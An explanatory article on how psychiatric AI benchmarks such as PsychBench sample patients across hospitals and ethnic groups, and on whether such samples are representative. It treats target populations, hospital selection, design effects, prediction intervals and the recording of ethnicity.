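# Ethnic and cultural diversity in psychiatric AI benchmarks, and whether sampling several hospitals makes results representative

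## What a psychiatric AI benchmark contains and how it produces a score

A psychiatric AI benchmark is a fixed set of patient cases, tasks and scoring rules that researchers use to compare how well AI models do a psychiatrist's work. Most of these models are now large language models (LLMs), AI systems that read and write text. Each task has a reference answer for each case, which is the diagnosis, drug or text that counts as correct. A scoring rule compares the model's answer with the reference answer and produces a number, and the model's score is the average of these numbers over all cases.

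No blood test or scan can confirm the diagnosis of most psychiatric disorders, so clinicians rely on what patients say, how they behave and their own interpretation of both. *A Comprehensive Review of Datasets for Clinical Mental Health AI Systems* (2025) notes that culture affects how people experience, express and interpret distress. A benchmark score earned on one group of patients may therefore not hold for another. Developers often respond to this problem by taking cases from several hospitals and ethnic groups and calling the results representative. Strictly, a sample is representative when results on it estimate, with known error, the results for a named target population, meaning the patients for whom the developers want the score to hold.

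A good example to think with is PsychBench. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PsychBench*, collected the records of 300 psychiatric inpatients, 100 from each of three Chinese hospitals, in Beijing, Wuhu and Dali, and wrote that this ensured "broad regional and cultural representation". They set 16 LLMs five tasks on these records:

- write the patient's main complaint in at most 20 words, with a structured summary of the illness;
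- give the principal diagnosis;
- weigh that diagnosis against two alternatives;
- recommend medication;
- answer questions about the course of the hospital stay.

Much stronger models have since replaced all 16, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so we can infer little about current systems from the scores. PsychBench is worth following for its sampling, which would raise the same questions if someone tested current models on it.

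### One case, from interview to score

Wang and colleagues print part of one case. In early 2020, a 58-year-old man began to ruminate and worry without apparent cause. His mood sank and he became reluctant to do anything.

What a patient reports in the interview depends on the words they have for their state, what they think a doctor wants to hear and what they would be ashamed to admit. A patient who regards low mood as a private matter may talk about poor sleep instead, and one who is speaking a second language may say less. Ethnicity and culture can therefore shape a case before anyone writes it down. Hospitals' admission decisions also determine which patients can appear in PsychBench, because it contains only inpatients.

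Then a clinician writes the record, which is the only information the model receives. For the diagnosis task, the PsychBench prompt contains the patient's age and gender, the history of the present illness, past medical, personal, family and treatment history, and the first physical examination, mental examination and test results after admission. Much of this is in the clinician's words. The record of the 58-year-old mentions "disordered thinking", which is a professional's term and probably not the patient's. How clinicians translate patients' accounts into such terms depends on training and local habit. If the clinician misunderstood the patient, the record contains the error and the model cannot ask anyone about it. Wang and colleagues do not list ethnic group among the prompt's fields, so it can reach the model only if the clinician happened to include something in the narrative that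 reveals it.

Each case also needs a reference answer. In PsychBench, an expert committee supplied these, except for medication, where the reference is whatever the patient's own doctor prescribed at discharge. Both are human judgments from within one medical system, and according to the acknowledgements, the committee that audited the clinical data was at the Beijing hospital. Reference answers deserve more suspicion than they usually get, because they can contain clinicians' biases. If clinicians tend to misread patients from some ethnic group, and the committee shares that tendency, a model will score higher for repeating the error than for getting the patient right.

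After receiving the record and instructions, the model must choose a diagnosis code from ICD-10, the tenth edition of the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. The prompt lists 77 disorders with their codes, including every disorder in the reference answers. The list keeps the outputs comparable, but it also removes a difficulty that psychiatrists face in practice, where a patient may have a disorder that is not on a given list.

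The last part of the benchmark is the scoring rule, which gives 1 for an exact match with the reference code. An answer that matches only the first three characters earns 0.5, because it has the right category of disorder but the wrong subtype. Anything else earns 0.

The case of the 58-year-old man shows how this rule works. In a separate part of their study, Wang and colleagues reproduce six psychiatrists' answers to his case. Five coded it F32.301, and the graders gave that code full marks on diagnosis. F32 is the category for a single depressive episode, and F32.3 means a severe one with psychotic symptoms. If F32.301 is the reference answer, a model that answers F32.1, a moderate episode, gets half a point even though it has missed the psychosis and understated the severity. A model that answers F33.3 gets both of these right but codes the depression as recurrent, and it scores zero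 because recurrent depression has its own category. The human graders gave the sixth psychiatrist, who also chose an F33.3 code, 2 out of 5. The rule is automatic and easy to apply, but it involves a judgment about which mistakes matter. Its effect on the average score also depends on the case mix, which is the make-up of a hospital's patients by diagnosis, age and severity. A hospital that admits many people with depression offers many more chances to confuse F32 with F33.

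GPT-4 had the highest diagnostic score, 56.06 ± 40.41%. The average over the 16 models was 48.54%, and the weakest, Hunyuan-lite, scored 31.50%. The figure after the ± makes sense as the standard deviation over cases, which measures how much the marks vary from patient to patient, and not as a margin of error. If the 300 cases were independent draws from one population, the standard error of GPT-4's average would be only about 2.3 points. Because a case can earn only three possible marks, the mean and standard deviation together determine how often each mark occurred: GPT-4 named the exact code for about 39% of patients, found the category but not the subtype for about 33%, and missed the category for about 27%. On the leaderboard, GPT-4's diagnosis result appears as 100.00 because Wang and colleagues rescale the scores so that the best of the 16 models on this task gets 100 and the weakest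 gets 20. The rescaled scores rank the models but don't show what share of patients a model diagnosed correctly.

Each of the three hospitals contributes 100 cases, so averaging also gives each one a third of the weight in the score, however many patients it treats in a year.

When Wang and colleagues sorted the models' diagnostic errors by cause, 64% were errors in assessing symptoms, such as missing a psychotic symptom or mistaking a depressive symptom for a manic one. Another 18% concerned the course of the illness, 11% its severity, and 6% were unclear diagnoses. Most of the errors were therefore in reading symptoms, where one would expect culture to make a difference, although this does not show that culture caused any of them.

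### Where benchmarks get their cases

Like PsychBench, MentalDx Bench uses hospital records. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MentalSeek-Dx*, built it from 712 de-identified health records covering 76 disorders, to which psychiatrists assigned diagnoses under ICD-11, the successor to ICD-10. The 18 LLMs they tested did well at naming the broad category but failed systematically at naming the specific disorder. Because such records come from real hospital patients, one can at least ask which population those patients came from.

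That question has no answer for textbook cases. Fouda, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *PSYCHIATRYBENCH*, drew 5,188 questions from psychiatric textbooks and casebooks, including the volume of clinical cases that accompanies the DSM-5-TR, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. Textbook authors pick cases for their teaching value, so the collection may test knowledge very well, but it doesn't match the mix of patients in any hospital. Fouda and colleagues place cultural matters outside the benchmark's scope and say that it would need a substantial expansion to cover them before regulatory or policy use.

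Other developers generate their cases. For *MENTALBENCH*, Song, Kang and colleagues (2026) worked with psychiatrists to encode the DSM-5 criteria for 23 disorders as a network of rules. For each case, a program selects symptoms that fit the rules and assigns them to an invented patient, and an LLM writes the case up as a medical chart or as the patient's own account. The reference answer follows from the rules that produced the case, so its accuracy depends on whether those rules are right rather than on the judgment of clinicians who may be biased. Each patient has an age, gender, occupation and marital status, taken from 100 combinations that another LLM wrote, but no ethnic group, and all of them speak English. Song and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how well the results apply to cultures where people express symptoms differently.

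Their benchmark also shows how much the scoring rule can matter. A model earns credit only if it names the complete set of correct diagnoses. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, scored 94.32% on the chart-style cases but 14.99% on deliberately ambiguous cases, where the reference answer consists of two diagnoses.

Two Chinese projects combine real and generated material. LingxiDiagBench pairs 16,000 synthetic consultations, which its developers matched to the distributions in real clinical data, with 1,709 verified cases from a single hospital, the Shanghai Mental Health Center. It scores models on finished transcripts and on live consultations in which the model questions a simulated patient. The developers keep the real cases on their own servers, which protects the patients and stops anyone from training a model on the test, but also prevents outsiders from checking who the patients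 are. *From Medical Records to Diagnostic Dialogues* (2025) describes PsyCoTalk, whose developers generated about 5,000 dialogues from 502 structured medical records and kept 3,000. Five psychiatrists judged a sample of 50 for realism and professional quality. The dialogues cannot contain more variety of background than the 502 records and the generating model put into them.

A benchmark can also use research interviews, in which the model reads a person's own words. In *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues (2026) used interviews in which 555 people talked about stressful experiences, coping and support, without direct questions about psychiatric symptoms. In a separate session, clinicians interviewed each participant using the SCID, a diagnostic interview with set questions, and the result became the reference answer. This standard is more uniform than a hospital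 chart. However, the sample was 77.8% white, and the remaining groups were so small that Zhu and colleagues merged them into a single "Non-White" category.

Their figures also show how the make-up of a sample affects a score. The best model classified depression with an accuracy of 0.86, but only 14.6% of participants had depression, so a program that answered "no" for everybody would have been right about 85% of the time. Zhu and colleagues also report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which allows for this imbalance. A coefficient of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect. Across models and disorders, it ranged from 0.16 to 0.38.

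| Benchmark | Source of cases | Number of items | People behind them |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsychBench, Wang and colleagues | Hospital records | 300 cases | 300 inpatients of three Chinese hospitals |
| MentalDx Bench, Sun and colleagues | Health records | 712 records | Patients with 76 different disorders |
| PsychiatryBench, Fouda and colleagues | Textbooks and casebooks | 5,188 questions | Teaching cases, no defined population |
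| MentalBench, Song and colleagues | Generated from DSM-5 rules | 24,750 cases | None |
| LingxiDiagBench | Generated, plus hospital cases | 16,000 dialogues and 1,709 cases | For the 1,709, patients of one Shanghai hospital |
| PsyCoTalk, *From Medical Records to Diagnostic Dialogues* | Generated from records | 3,000 dialogues | Patients behind 502 records |
| Stress interviews, Zhu and colleagues | Research interviews | 555 interviews | 555 adults, 77.8% white |

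A benchmark with more items does not necessarily include more patients. The largest benchmark in the table includes none, while each case in PsychBench, which has the fewest items, comes from a different inpatient.

Mental health datasets in general have similar gaps. *A Comprehensive Review of Datasets for Clinical Mental Health AI Systems* finds that most clinical datasets come from English-speaking or Chinese-speaking settings, and that South and Southeast Asia, the Middle East, Africa, and Central and South America are largely missing. *Mental Health Disorder Detection Beyond Social Media* (2026), a survey of text datasets, also finds that English dominates and that none of the freely available English datasets comes from a clinical setting. Researchers who want to test a model on patients from Lagos or Dhaka will probably have to collect the cases themselves.

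### How often researchers record ethnic group

Readers can judge whether a score holds for an ethnic group only if they know, at least, whether the sample included any of its members. Most studies of clinical AI do not report this. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Adolescents’ Mental Health Care* (Sharma, Yaffe and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 88 papers, of which 34 (38.6%) reported race or ethnicity. (The paper's discussion section gives the figure as "less than a third", which does not match its table.) Participants in those 34 papers were mainly white.

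Ethnic reporting is less common across medicine as a whole. *Gender and racial bias unveiled*, a review of 390 studies of clinical AI, found no ethnic breakdown for about 84% of models worldwide, against 44% of those from the United States. Excluding the American models raises the worldwide figure to about 93% (304 of 326). Ethnic reporting in clinical AI is thus largely an American practice. PsychBench, a Chinese benchmark, gives some ethnic figures, which is more than most studies provide.

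The habit extends beyond AI research. *When psychiatry does not learn* cites a count by Pedersen and colleagues, who found that 43% of 125 articles in the *American Journal of Psychiatry* reported race or ethnicity. It also cites a more encouraging result from London, where Dima and colleagues found that the ethnic make-up of research participants broadly matched that of a mental health trust's eligible patients. This comparison was possible only because ethnicity had been recorded for both the participants and the patients they were meant to represent.

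Demographic records can also reveal imbalances, as they did in the related field of dementia. Singhal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Geographic and demographic gaps in publicly available Alzheimer's disease datasets*, examined 24 public datasets and found that in nine of them more than 80% of participants were white. Only seven reported any Black participants. Without such figures, developers could not tell how unbalanced the data are or which groups they need more patients from. PsychBench allows only a partial check because its table of patient characteristics gives ethnic groups for two of the three hospitals and leaves the third blank.

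## Defining the target population and choosing hospitals

Readers can judge whether a sample matches its target population only if the developers define that population. "Psychiatric patients in China" is too vague, because it could mean everyone who had a disorder in the past year, everyone who saw a psychiatrist, or only the people now in hospital. A usable definition names the diagnoses, ages, places, care settings and dates, and it depends on the model's intended use. A model that will suggest diagnoses on hospital wards should be tested on inpatients, but most users of a public chatbot will never have seen a psychiatrist, so hospital patients would not represent them.

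Small differences in wording can greatly change the target population. Caixin Global's *China mandates nationwide mental health coverage by 2030* (2026) reports that 16.6% of Chinese adults have mental disorders. *Resources and Workforce in Top-Tier Psychiatric Hospitals in China* (Xia, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) cites the same percentage for people who have had a disorder at any time in their lives, which includes many who have been well for years. It cites 9.3% for the past twelve months.

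### Who drops out before the test set

A person enters a benchmark like PsychBench only after seeking medical care, reaching a specialist, going into hospital and leaving a complete record. Most people with depression in China do not get past the first step. The main evidence comes from the China Mental Health Survey, whose interviewers questioned 28,140 adults between 2013 and 2015. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence, role impairment, and mental health service utilization of depressive disorders*, note that only 9.5% of adults with a depressive disorder had received treatment in the previous year. In their own analysis of participants aged 60 and over, 11.3% of those with a depressive disorder had used any mental health service.

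*Patterns and correlates of major depression in Chinese adults*, a study of half a million people, found that 60% of those with a major depressive episode had sought help, but only 15% from a medical professional. A benchmark built from medical records therefore misses people who sought help only from people outside the medical profession.

People who do look for a doctor may find no specialist nearby. The news site Sixth Tone cites a 2015 study that found 41% of Chinese counties had no institution providing mental health services. *Rapid treatment center for depression in China* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower figure of 12.3% of county-level districts without a mental health institution, and reports that 31.1% have no psychiatric beds. It puts the treatment rate for depression at 5.1% in rural areas and 8.9% in cities.

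Regional averages hide large differences in the supply of mental health beds. According to *Equity assessment of the distribution of mental health beds in China*, the number of beds per 10,000 people in 2020 ranged from 0.36 in Tibet to 9.10 in neighbouring Sichuan, both in western China. Within Hunan province, *Mental health resources and its equity in Central South of China* found between 3.6 and 12.1 beds per 10,000 people, depending on the city.

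Ethnic minorities make up 8.9% of China's population, or about 125 million people, and many of them live in remote areas. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Ethnic Disparities in Mental Health Among Adults in China* that these areas are hard to serve because they have too few professionals, weak infrastructure, thinly spread populations and complex migration. Minority patients who appear in a hospital's records have already overcome these obstacles, and may well speak better Mandarin or have more money than those who never reached one.

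A definition of the target population needs dates because access to care is changing. Caixin Global reports that an April 2026 directive requires every county and district to offer outpatient psychiatric care by 2030. If this works, people who now go untreated will begin to appear in clinics, and a benchmark built from earlier patients will cover a narrower group than the clinics then treat.

Sampling only inpatients excludes most of the remaining patients. The three Beijing hospitals in the survey by Xia and colleagues recorded about 1.05 million outpatient visits and 19,248 discharges in 2018, or roughly 55 visits for each discharge. This ratio overstates the loss because one patient may make many visits, but an inpatient benchmark still leaves out the outpatients who make most of the visits. Outpatients also differ from inpatients, and *Help-Seeking Behaviors and Related Factors in Chinese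 Patients With Major Depressive Disorder* notes that depression is milder in the community than among people in outpatient or inpatient care.

The last group of patients is lost because their records are incomplete. In *Predicting the future of neuroimaging predictive models in mental health*, Tejavibulya, Rolison and colleagues (2022) warn that data go missing more often in clinical populations, and that dropping incomplete cases can bias results. They write about brain scans, where people with severe symptoms fail quality checks more often, but hospital records carry a similar risk. PsychBench uses complete records of the hospital stay, and its medication task needs a prescription at discharge. Patients who left early or moved to another hospital are less likely to have a complete record and a discharge prescription. Wang and colleagues do not report how many records they rejected.

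Some countries have few electronic health records from which to build a benchmark. Mohamed (2026), in *Strengthening mental health care in Somalia through artificial intelligence*, reports that such records are largely absent there, that specialists work mainly in the major cities, and that patients often turn first to traditional and religious healers. A Somali benchmark drawn from existing electronic records would cover very few of the country's patients.

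These losses matter because models perform better on some patients than on others. Suppose a model scores 70 on severe cases and 40 on mild ones. It would average 64 on a ward where 80% of patients are severe cases, but 46 in a community clinic where only 20% are. Adding more such wards would not bring the ward average closer to the clinic's. *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (2020) gives the general rule that no sample size can overcome bias in the sampling frame, the list from which researchers draw the sample.

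With little extra work, developers can show where patients are lost by publishing a count for each step they control: patients the hospital treated in the period, those it admitted, those with an eligible diagnosis, those with a complete record, and those included in the benchmark. Splitting each count by ethnic group would also show where minority patients are lost.

### What "representative" can mean

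In 1979 and 1980, the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller published four papers on the phrase "representative sampling" because they thought people used it loosely. They found six uses of the phrase, which *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) applies to AI datasets. PsychBench fits some of these uses much better than others.

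| Meaning of "representative" | What it asks of a psychiatric test set | How PsychBench fits |
|---|---|---|
| A claim with nothing behind it | Nothing | Fits the promise that findings apply "across various ethnic and cultural contexts" |
| No selective forces | Chance alone decides which eligible patients enter | Does not fit: the team picked the hospitals and shaped the mix of diagnoses |
| Miniature | Groups appear in the same proportions as in the population | Does not fit: each hospital supplies 100 cases, whatever its size |
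| Typical or ideal | Hospitals or patients are average or model examples | Fits the reasons given for the three hospitals |
| Coverage | Every relevant group appears at least once | Fits in part: three regions, but no outpatients or general hospitals |
| A sampling method explained later | A full account of how the draw worked | Fits in part: the hospitals have names, but the way of picking patients is unclear |

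Developers can rarely build a test set that both matches the population's proportions and includes enough patients from every group. A proportional sample of 300 patients from China would include about 27 from ethnic minorities, which is fewer than one on average for each of the 55 recognised minority groups. Developers could include more patients from small groups, but they would then need to reweight the scores to estimate the average for the whole population.

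A sample that is a miniature of the population also becomes impossible as the list of features grows. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite researchers who tried to balance the image collection ImageNet by demographic group but could do so for only one attribute at a time, because combinations such as race and gender left too few images. Patient samples quickly run into the same problem. Four regions, three types of hospital, two sexes, three age bands and five diagnoses make 360 combinations, which is more than the number of cases in PsychBench.

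*Sampling in Software Engineering Research* adds that a sample can be representative on one feature but not another. For example, a benchmark may match the national balance of men and women but contain far too many severe cases. Readers therefore learn little from the word "representative" unless the developers name both the population and the features on which they compared the sample with it.

The strict sense of "representative" requires a known error, and of the six meanings, only the absence of selective forces leads directly to one. If people are selected by chance, researchers can use probability theory to estimate how far the sample is likely to differ from its population. A sample that covers every group or contains typical members can still be useful, for example to check whether a model fails badly anywhere. But researchers cannot know the size of the error in the model's average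 score unless chance also played a part in the selection.

### Why region and type of hospital matter

Hospitals differ in whom they treat, partly because smaller hospitals tend to refer their hardest cases to larger ones. A leading hospital therefore sees more patients whose earlier treatment failed. These patients have long histories and have already tried many drugs, which makes diagnosis and the choice of medication harder. *A Digital System (YouXin) to Facilitate Self-Management by People With Psychosis* describes Chinese service users as overwhelmingly concentrated in tertiary psychiatric hospitals, the highest of the country's hospital grades.

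Hospitals also differ in how they treat people, even within one city. In 2018, the average stays in the three Beijing hospitals surveyed by Xia and colleagues were 26, 38 and 69 days. Across all 41 hospitals in the survey, the number of psychiatrists per bed ranged from 0.07 to 0.36. Doctors with more patients probably write shorter notes, and longer stays produce longer files.

Wang and colleagues found that the models' medication scores fell as the text they had to read grew longer, while their scores for weighing alternative diagnoses rose. Length may not be the cause, since longer records may come from more complicated patients. But if it is, a model could look worse at prescribing when tested on records from a hospital whose doctors write long notes than on records from one whose doctors write short notes, even if both hospitals treat the same kinds of patients.

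Diagnostic habits also vary between hospitals, and they shape the reference answers. When a patient is severely depressed and hears voices, doctors at one hospital may lean towards diagnosing depression with psychotic symptoms, and those at another towards schizophrenia. The same answer from a model can then be scored as correct at one hospital and incorrect at the other.

Hospitals also differ in the treatments they can offer. Shi and colleagues describe a team at Beijing Anding Hospital, the Beijing site in PsychBench, that gives daily magnetic seizure therapy, which induces seizures with magnetic fields. The equipment is large and expensive, and Chinese health insurance has no separate fee code for it. China approved a nasal spray of the fast-acting antidepressant esketamine in 2023, but its use remains limited, partly because of its cost. PsychBench takes its medication answers from discharge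 prescriptions, so those answers can reflect what the hospital could offer as well as what the patient needed.

### Four ways of choosing hospitals

Developers can choose hospitals by convenience, on purpose, at random, or at random within groups, which statisticians call strata.

| Method | How it works | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convenience | Take the hospitals that the team already works with | Quick and cheap | These hospitals probably share research interests, software and training |
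| Purposive | Pick hospitals that differ in ways the team thinks important | Ensures contrast with few sites | Features that nobody considered can still be unbalanced |
| Simple random | Draw hospitals by lot from a complete list | Gives a known error | A small draw can miss whole regions |
| Stratified random | Divide the list by region and type, then draw by lot within each part | Combines coverage with a known error | Needs a good list and more hospitals |

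Statisticians have argued about purposive selection for more than a century. According to *The First Controversy*, the Norwegian Anders Kiær proposed in 1895 to study part of a population instead of all of it, provided that researchers chose the part to reflect the whole in miniature. Jerzy Neyman (1934) compared purposive selection with random sampling from strata and firmly favored random sampling. He discussed an Italian sample for which Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani had picked 29 of the country's 214 districts to match the national averages on seven characteristics. But the sample represented the country poorly on other characteristics.

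*Sample representation in the social sciences* defends purposive choice, arguing that a sample is representative if it is balanced on all relevant features, however the researchers obtained it. I find this definition hard to fault but difficult to apply to psychiatric AI, because nobody yet knows which features of a hospital affect a model's score.

A random draw of very few hospitals, though, can miss a whole region. Of the 41 top-tier hospitals that Xia and colleagues surveyed, 12 are in western China, so three drawn at random would include none from the west about a third of the time. A team that can include only three hospitals may reasonably choose ones that differ from each other, as long as it doesn't report a margin of error for the whole country.

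With more sites, stratified random selection is the better option. The developers first need a list of hospitals. *A minority among Chinese psychiatrists* reports 2,277 mental hospitals in China at the end of 2022, but a list of these would be incomplete, because about 17% of psychiatric beds in 2015 were in general hospitals, according to Xia and colleagues. Dividing hospitals by four regions and three types of institution (top-tier psychiatric hospitals, other psychiatric hospitals, and psychiatric departments of general hospitals) gives 12 strata. Randomly choosing two hospitals from each stratum gives 24 hospitals, and 12 or 13 patients from each hospital bring the total to about 300. Each stratum needs at least two hospitals, because one alone can't show how much hospitals within a stratum differ.

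Larger hospitals should have a higher chance of selection. If that chance is proportional to admissions, and each selected hospital supplies the same number of randomly chosen patients, every patient in the stratum has the same chance of being included in the sample. Equal numbers per hospital, as in PsychBench, would be appropriate under this scheme.

The drawback is the work required of each of the 24 hospitals, which has to approve the study, extract records and remove names. Some will refuse, and this makes the sample selective again because hospitals with few staff or poor records are the most likely to decline. Official backing can help. Xia and colleagues got answers from every hospital they approached after provincial health commissions had notified the hospitals. If a hospital still refuses, the developers can draw a replacement from the same stratum and publish the refusal.

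Random selection at one stage of sampling cannot make up for convenience sampling at another. Guo and colleagues randomly selected 160 Chinese cities and districts, giving larger ones a higher chance of selection, and then communities and villages within them. But their interviewers recruited people on the street, which produced too many young participants, and the team corrected for this with quotas for age and sex. They also excluded anyone with a history of schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. Guo and colleagues call the sample of 30,054 people nationally representative, but people too depressed to leave the house were very unlikely to be recruited. A benchmark has the same weakness if its developers choose hospitals at random but let each one pick its most instructive cases.

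### PsychBench's three hospitals

Wang and colleagues chose their hospitals deliberately. They present Beijing Anding Hospital as the highest level of psychiatric care in China, the Fourth People's Hospital of Wuhu as a reflection of ordinary resources in central China, and the Second People's Hospital of Dali as an example of services in more remote areas. This is a better choice than three famous hospitals in big cities would have been, because it includes patients from a smaller city and from a region with many ethnic minorities. It also gives a model more chances to fail than a single-site benchmark does.

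The three hospitals still leave large gaps. Under the regional scheme that Xia and colleagues use, they are in eastern, central and western China, and none is in the north-east. The only western hospital, in Dali, has to represent a region that includes both Tibet and Sichuan. All three are specialist hospitals and all the patients are inpatients, so the benchmark excludes people treated in outpatient clinics, general hospitals or primary care.

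The choice of patients within the hospitals also raises doubts. Wang and colleagues say they followed the distribution of diagnoses at each hospital, with a focus on schizophrenia and mood disorders. But the first hospital in their table of patient characteristics, presumably Beijing, has exactly 20 patients in each of five diagnostic categories: schizophrenia, manic episode, bipolar disorder, single depressive episode and recurrent depression. Hospitals do not admit patients in such even numbers, so this looks like a quota. We therefore cannot use these cases to estimate how often a model would be right on that hospital's ordinary wards.

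The third hospital must be the one in Dali, because 32 of its patients belong to the Bai, an ethnic group centred there. Its patients are younger than those at the other two hospitals, with a median age of 26.5 against 35 and 38.5. About a quarter are 15 or younger, and 44 are students. Only 7 have schizophrenia, compared with 45 at the second hospital. If a model did worse in Dali, the reason could be the region, the patients' ethnic group, their age, their diagnoses or the way the doctors write. With only one hospital of each kind, no analysis can fully separate these explanations.

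The paper is also inconsistent about where the data came from. The methods section describes 100 cases from each of three hospitals, but the acknowledgements list only Beijing Anding Hospital as the source of the clinical data. Some patients are Bai, so it is unlikely that all the cases are from Beijing, and the acknowledgements are probably incomplete. The paper should still state which hospital supplied which data, because the benchmark's main claim rests on its choice of sites.

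Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not hold outside China. The findings may not hold within China either, for any kind of hospital or patient the study left out.

### How much information 300 cases carry

Even if the hospitals are well chosen, 100 cases from one hospital give less information about the country than 100 cases from 100 hospitals. Patients at one hospital share doctors, record templates and referral routes, so scores on their cases tend to be similar. The design effect measures how much information is lost to this similarity.

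Think of a model's mark on one case as the sum of an overall average, a part that all cases from the same hospital share, and a part peculiar to the case. Let τ² be the variance of the hospital part and σ² the variance of the case part. The share of the total variance that lies between hospitals, known as the intraclass correlation, is

ρ = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Now take k hospitals with m cases each. The hospital parts average out over only k draws, while the case parts average out over all km cases. The variance of the model's score is therefore

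τ²/k + σ²/(km).

If all the cases were independent, it would be (τ² + σ²)/(km). Dividing the true variance by this simpler one gives

design effect = (mτ² + σ²) / (τ² + σ²) = mρ + (1 − ρ) = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 100 cases per hospital and ρ = 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98. PsychBench's 300 cases would then give about as much information as 101 independent cases. With ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 5.95, and the 300 cases would give about as much information as 50 independent cases.

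A correlation (ρ) of only 0.02 between cases from the same hospital raises the standard error of GPT-4's average diagnosis mark to 4.0 points, from the 2.3 points expected if cases were independent. If ρ is 0.05, the standard error is 5.7 points. GPT-4's marks have a spread of 40 points, so a ρ of 0.02 means that the hospitals' true averages differ with a standard deviation of about 5.7 points, which would be unsurprising given how much hospitals vary. Wang and colleagues report scores only for the three hospitals together, so readers cannot estimate the actual ρ.

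| Hospitals × cases from each | Total cases | Worth in independent cases, ρ = 0.02 | Worth in independent cases, ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 | 300 | 101 | 50 |
| 6 × 50 | 300 | 152 | 87 |
| 30 × 10 | 300 | 254 | 207 |
| 3 × 1,000 | 3,000 | 143 | 59 |

Collecting more cases from the same three hospitals soon adds little information. As the number of cases per hospital (m) grows, the effective sample size approaches k/ρ, where k is the number of hospitals and ρ is the correlation between cases from the same hospital. For three hospitals, this limit is 150 independent cases at ρ = 0.02 and 60 at ρ = 0.05. At either value, thirty hospitals with 10 cases each give a larger effective sample than three hospitals with 1,000 each, with a tenth of the records.

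The effect of clustering can be seen in large surveys. Wang, Hou and colleagues estimated that 4.1% of older Chinese adults had a depressive disorder in the past year, with a 95% confidence interval, allowing for clustering, of 3.2% to 4.9%. If their 7,454 participants had been a simple random sample, the interval would have been about 3.65% to 4.55%. The published interval is nearly twice as wide, which implies a design effect of about 3.6. Part of this comes from the survey's weights, but the survey spread its participants over 157 places, compared with three for PsychBench.

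The sample-size calculation for PsychBench does not account for hospitals. Wang and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 86 patients to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation at the 5% significance level. The standard formula gives that number for each of two separate groups of independent patients. Half a standard deviation is about 20 points on the diagnosis task, but GPT-4 led the next-best models by only 3. The calculation therefore gives little reason to think the benchmark is precise, and no reason to think its results apply beyond the three hospitals.

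The design effect matters more for some uses of the data than for others. When developers compare two models on the same test, a hospital with difficult cases lowers both scores, so much of the hospital effect cancels out of the difference between them. If the developers want to draw conclusions only about these three hospitals, differences between hospitals add no sampling error, although the developers would still need a random sample of patients within each.

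### What to expect at a new hospital

A hospital director who is thinking of buying a system wants to know how it will do on the director's own patients, and an average over other hospitals does not answer that. A prediction interval gives a range that should contain the score at one new hospital. For k hospitals whose scores have mean x̄ and standard deviation s, it is

x̄ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k),

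where t comes from Student's t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. Under the root, the 1 stands for the new hospital's own departure from the average and the 1/k for the uncertainty about the average itself.

Suppose a model scores 50, 55 and 60 at three hospitals. The mean is 55, the standard deviation is 5, and t for a 95% interval with three hospitals is 4.30. The prediction interval for another hospital's score is therefore 55 ± 4.30 × 5 × 1.155, or about 30 to 80, so its director could expect anything from a poor result to a very good one. Treating the 300 cases as independent, with marks as widely spread as GPT-4's, would give 55 ± 4.6, which looks far more precise but is an interval for the average score.

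With six hospitals and the same standard deviation, t falls to 2.57 and the interval narrows to about 41 to 69. Most of the narrowing comes from the smaller t. Three scores are too few to estimate precisely how much hospitals differ, so t is larger with three hospitals to allow for the possibility that their scores happened to be unusually close together.

Some of the spread between hospitals' scores is due to chance. If marks vary as widely as GPT-4's, the average of 100 cases has a standard error of about 4 points, so three identical hospitals would often produce scores several points apart. The interval therefore predicts a new hospital's score on a test of similar size. Long-run averages would vary somewhat less between hospitals.

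The prediction interval assumes that hospital scores roughly follow a normal distribution. More importantly, the interval and the design effect both assume that the hospitals were drawn at random from the target population. Without random selection, one can still calculate both numbers, but they lose their meaning. The average may be off in a direction nobody can determine, for example because hospitals that join research projects keep better records. The spread may also be wrong, since hospitals that already work together may resemble each other, which makes the interval too narrow, and hospitals picked for contrast may differ more than usual, which makes it too wide.

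PsychBench's sample could misrepresent the variation between hospitals in two ways. Its team chose a leading hospital and a remote one for their differences, which may exaggerate the variation among specialist hospitals. The sample also includes no general hospitals, so it misses any variation between them and specialist hospitals. An interval calculated from the three PsychBench sites, however wide, would not apply to the psychiatric department of a county general hospital, which had no chance of selection.

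## Including ethnic minority patients in sufficient numbers

A model can score well on average and still do badly on Tibetan patients, and a benchmark with only three Tibetan patients will not reveal this. Wang and colleagues deliberately included minority patients in PsychBench. They argue that living habits, culture and health beliefs differ between ethnic groups, and that these differences may affect how an illness develops and presents, how patients communicate with their doctors, and whether they take their medication. To test these claims, developers must record more than each patient's ethnicity and include many more patients from each group than most benchmarks do.

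### What to record about each patient

In China the easiest thing to record is the official ethnic category on the patient's identity card. The census uses the same categories, so developers can compare their sample with the population. But the state drew the boundaries of these categories. The Bai of Dali, also known as Minjia, became an official nationality through an identification project in the 1950s, according to Academia Sinica's *Fortress Village*. Some groups never gained recognition, and Guo and colleagues note that their members have been absorbed into the Han or other recognised groups. The Mosuo, for example, are officially classed as Naxi but do not see themselves that way. Developers should therefore also ask patients to describe their ethnicity in their own words.

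| What to record | What it can show | What it cannot stand for |
|---|---|---|
| Official category | How the sample compares with the census | The patient's language, beliefs or sense of identity |
| Self-described ethnicity | Identity, including mixed families and unrecognised groups | A census category, unless the patient gives that too |
| Language of the interview, first language, use of an interpreter | How easily the patient could describe symptoms | Ethnic group, since many minority patients speak Mandarin well |
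| Migration: birthplace and years in the present home | Whether the patient belongs to the local population | Culture, since people move within regions as well as between them |
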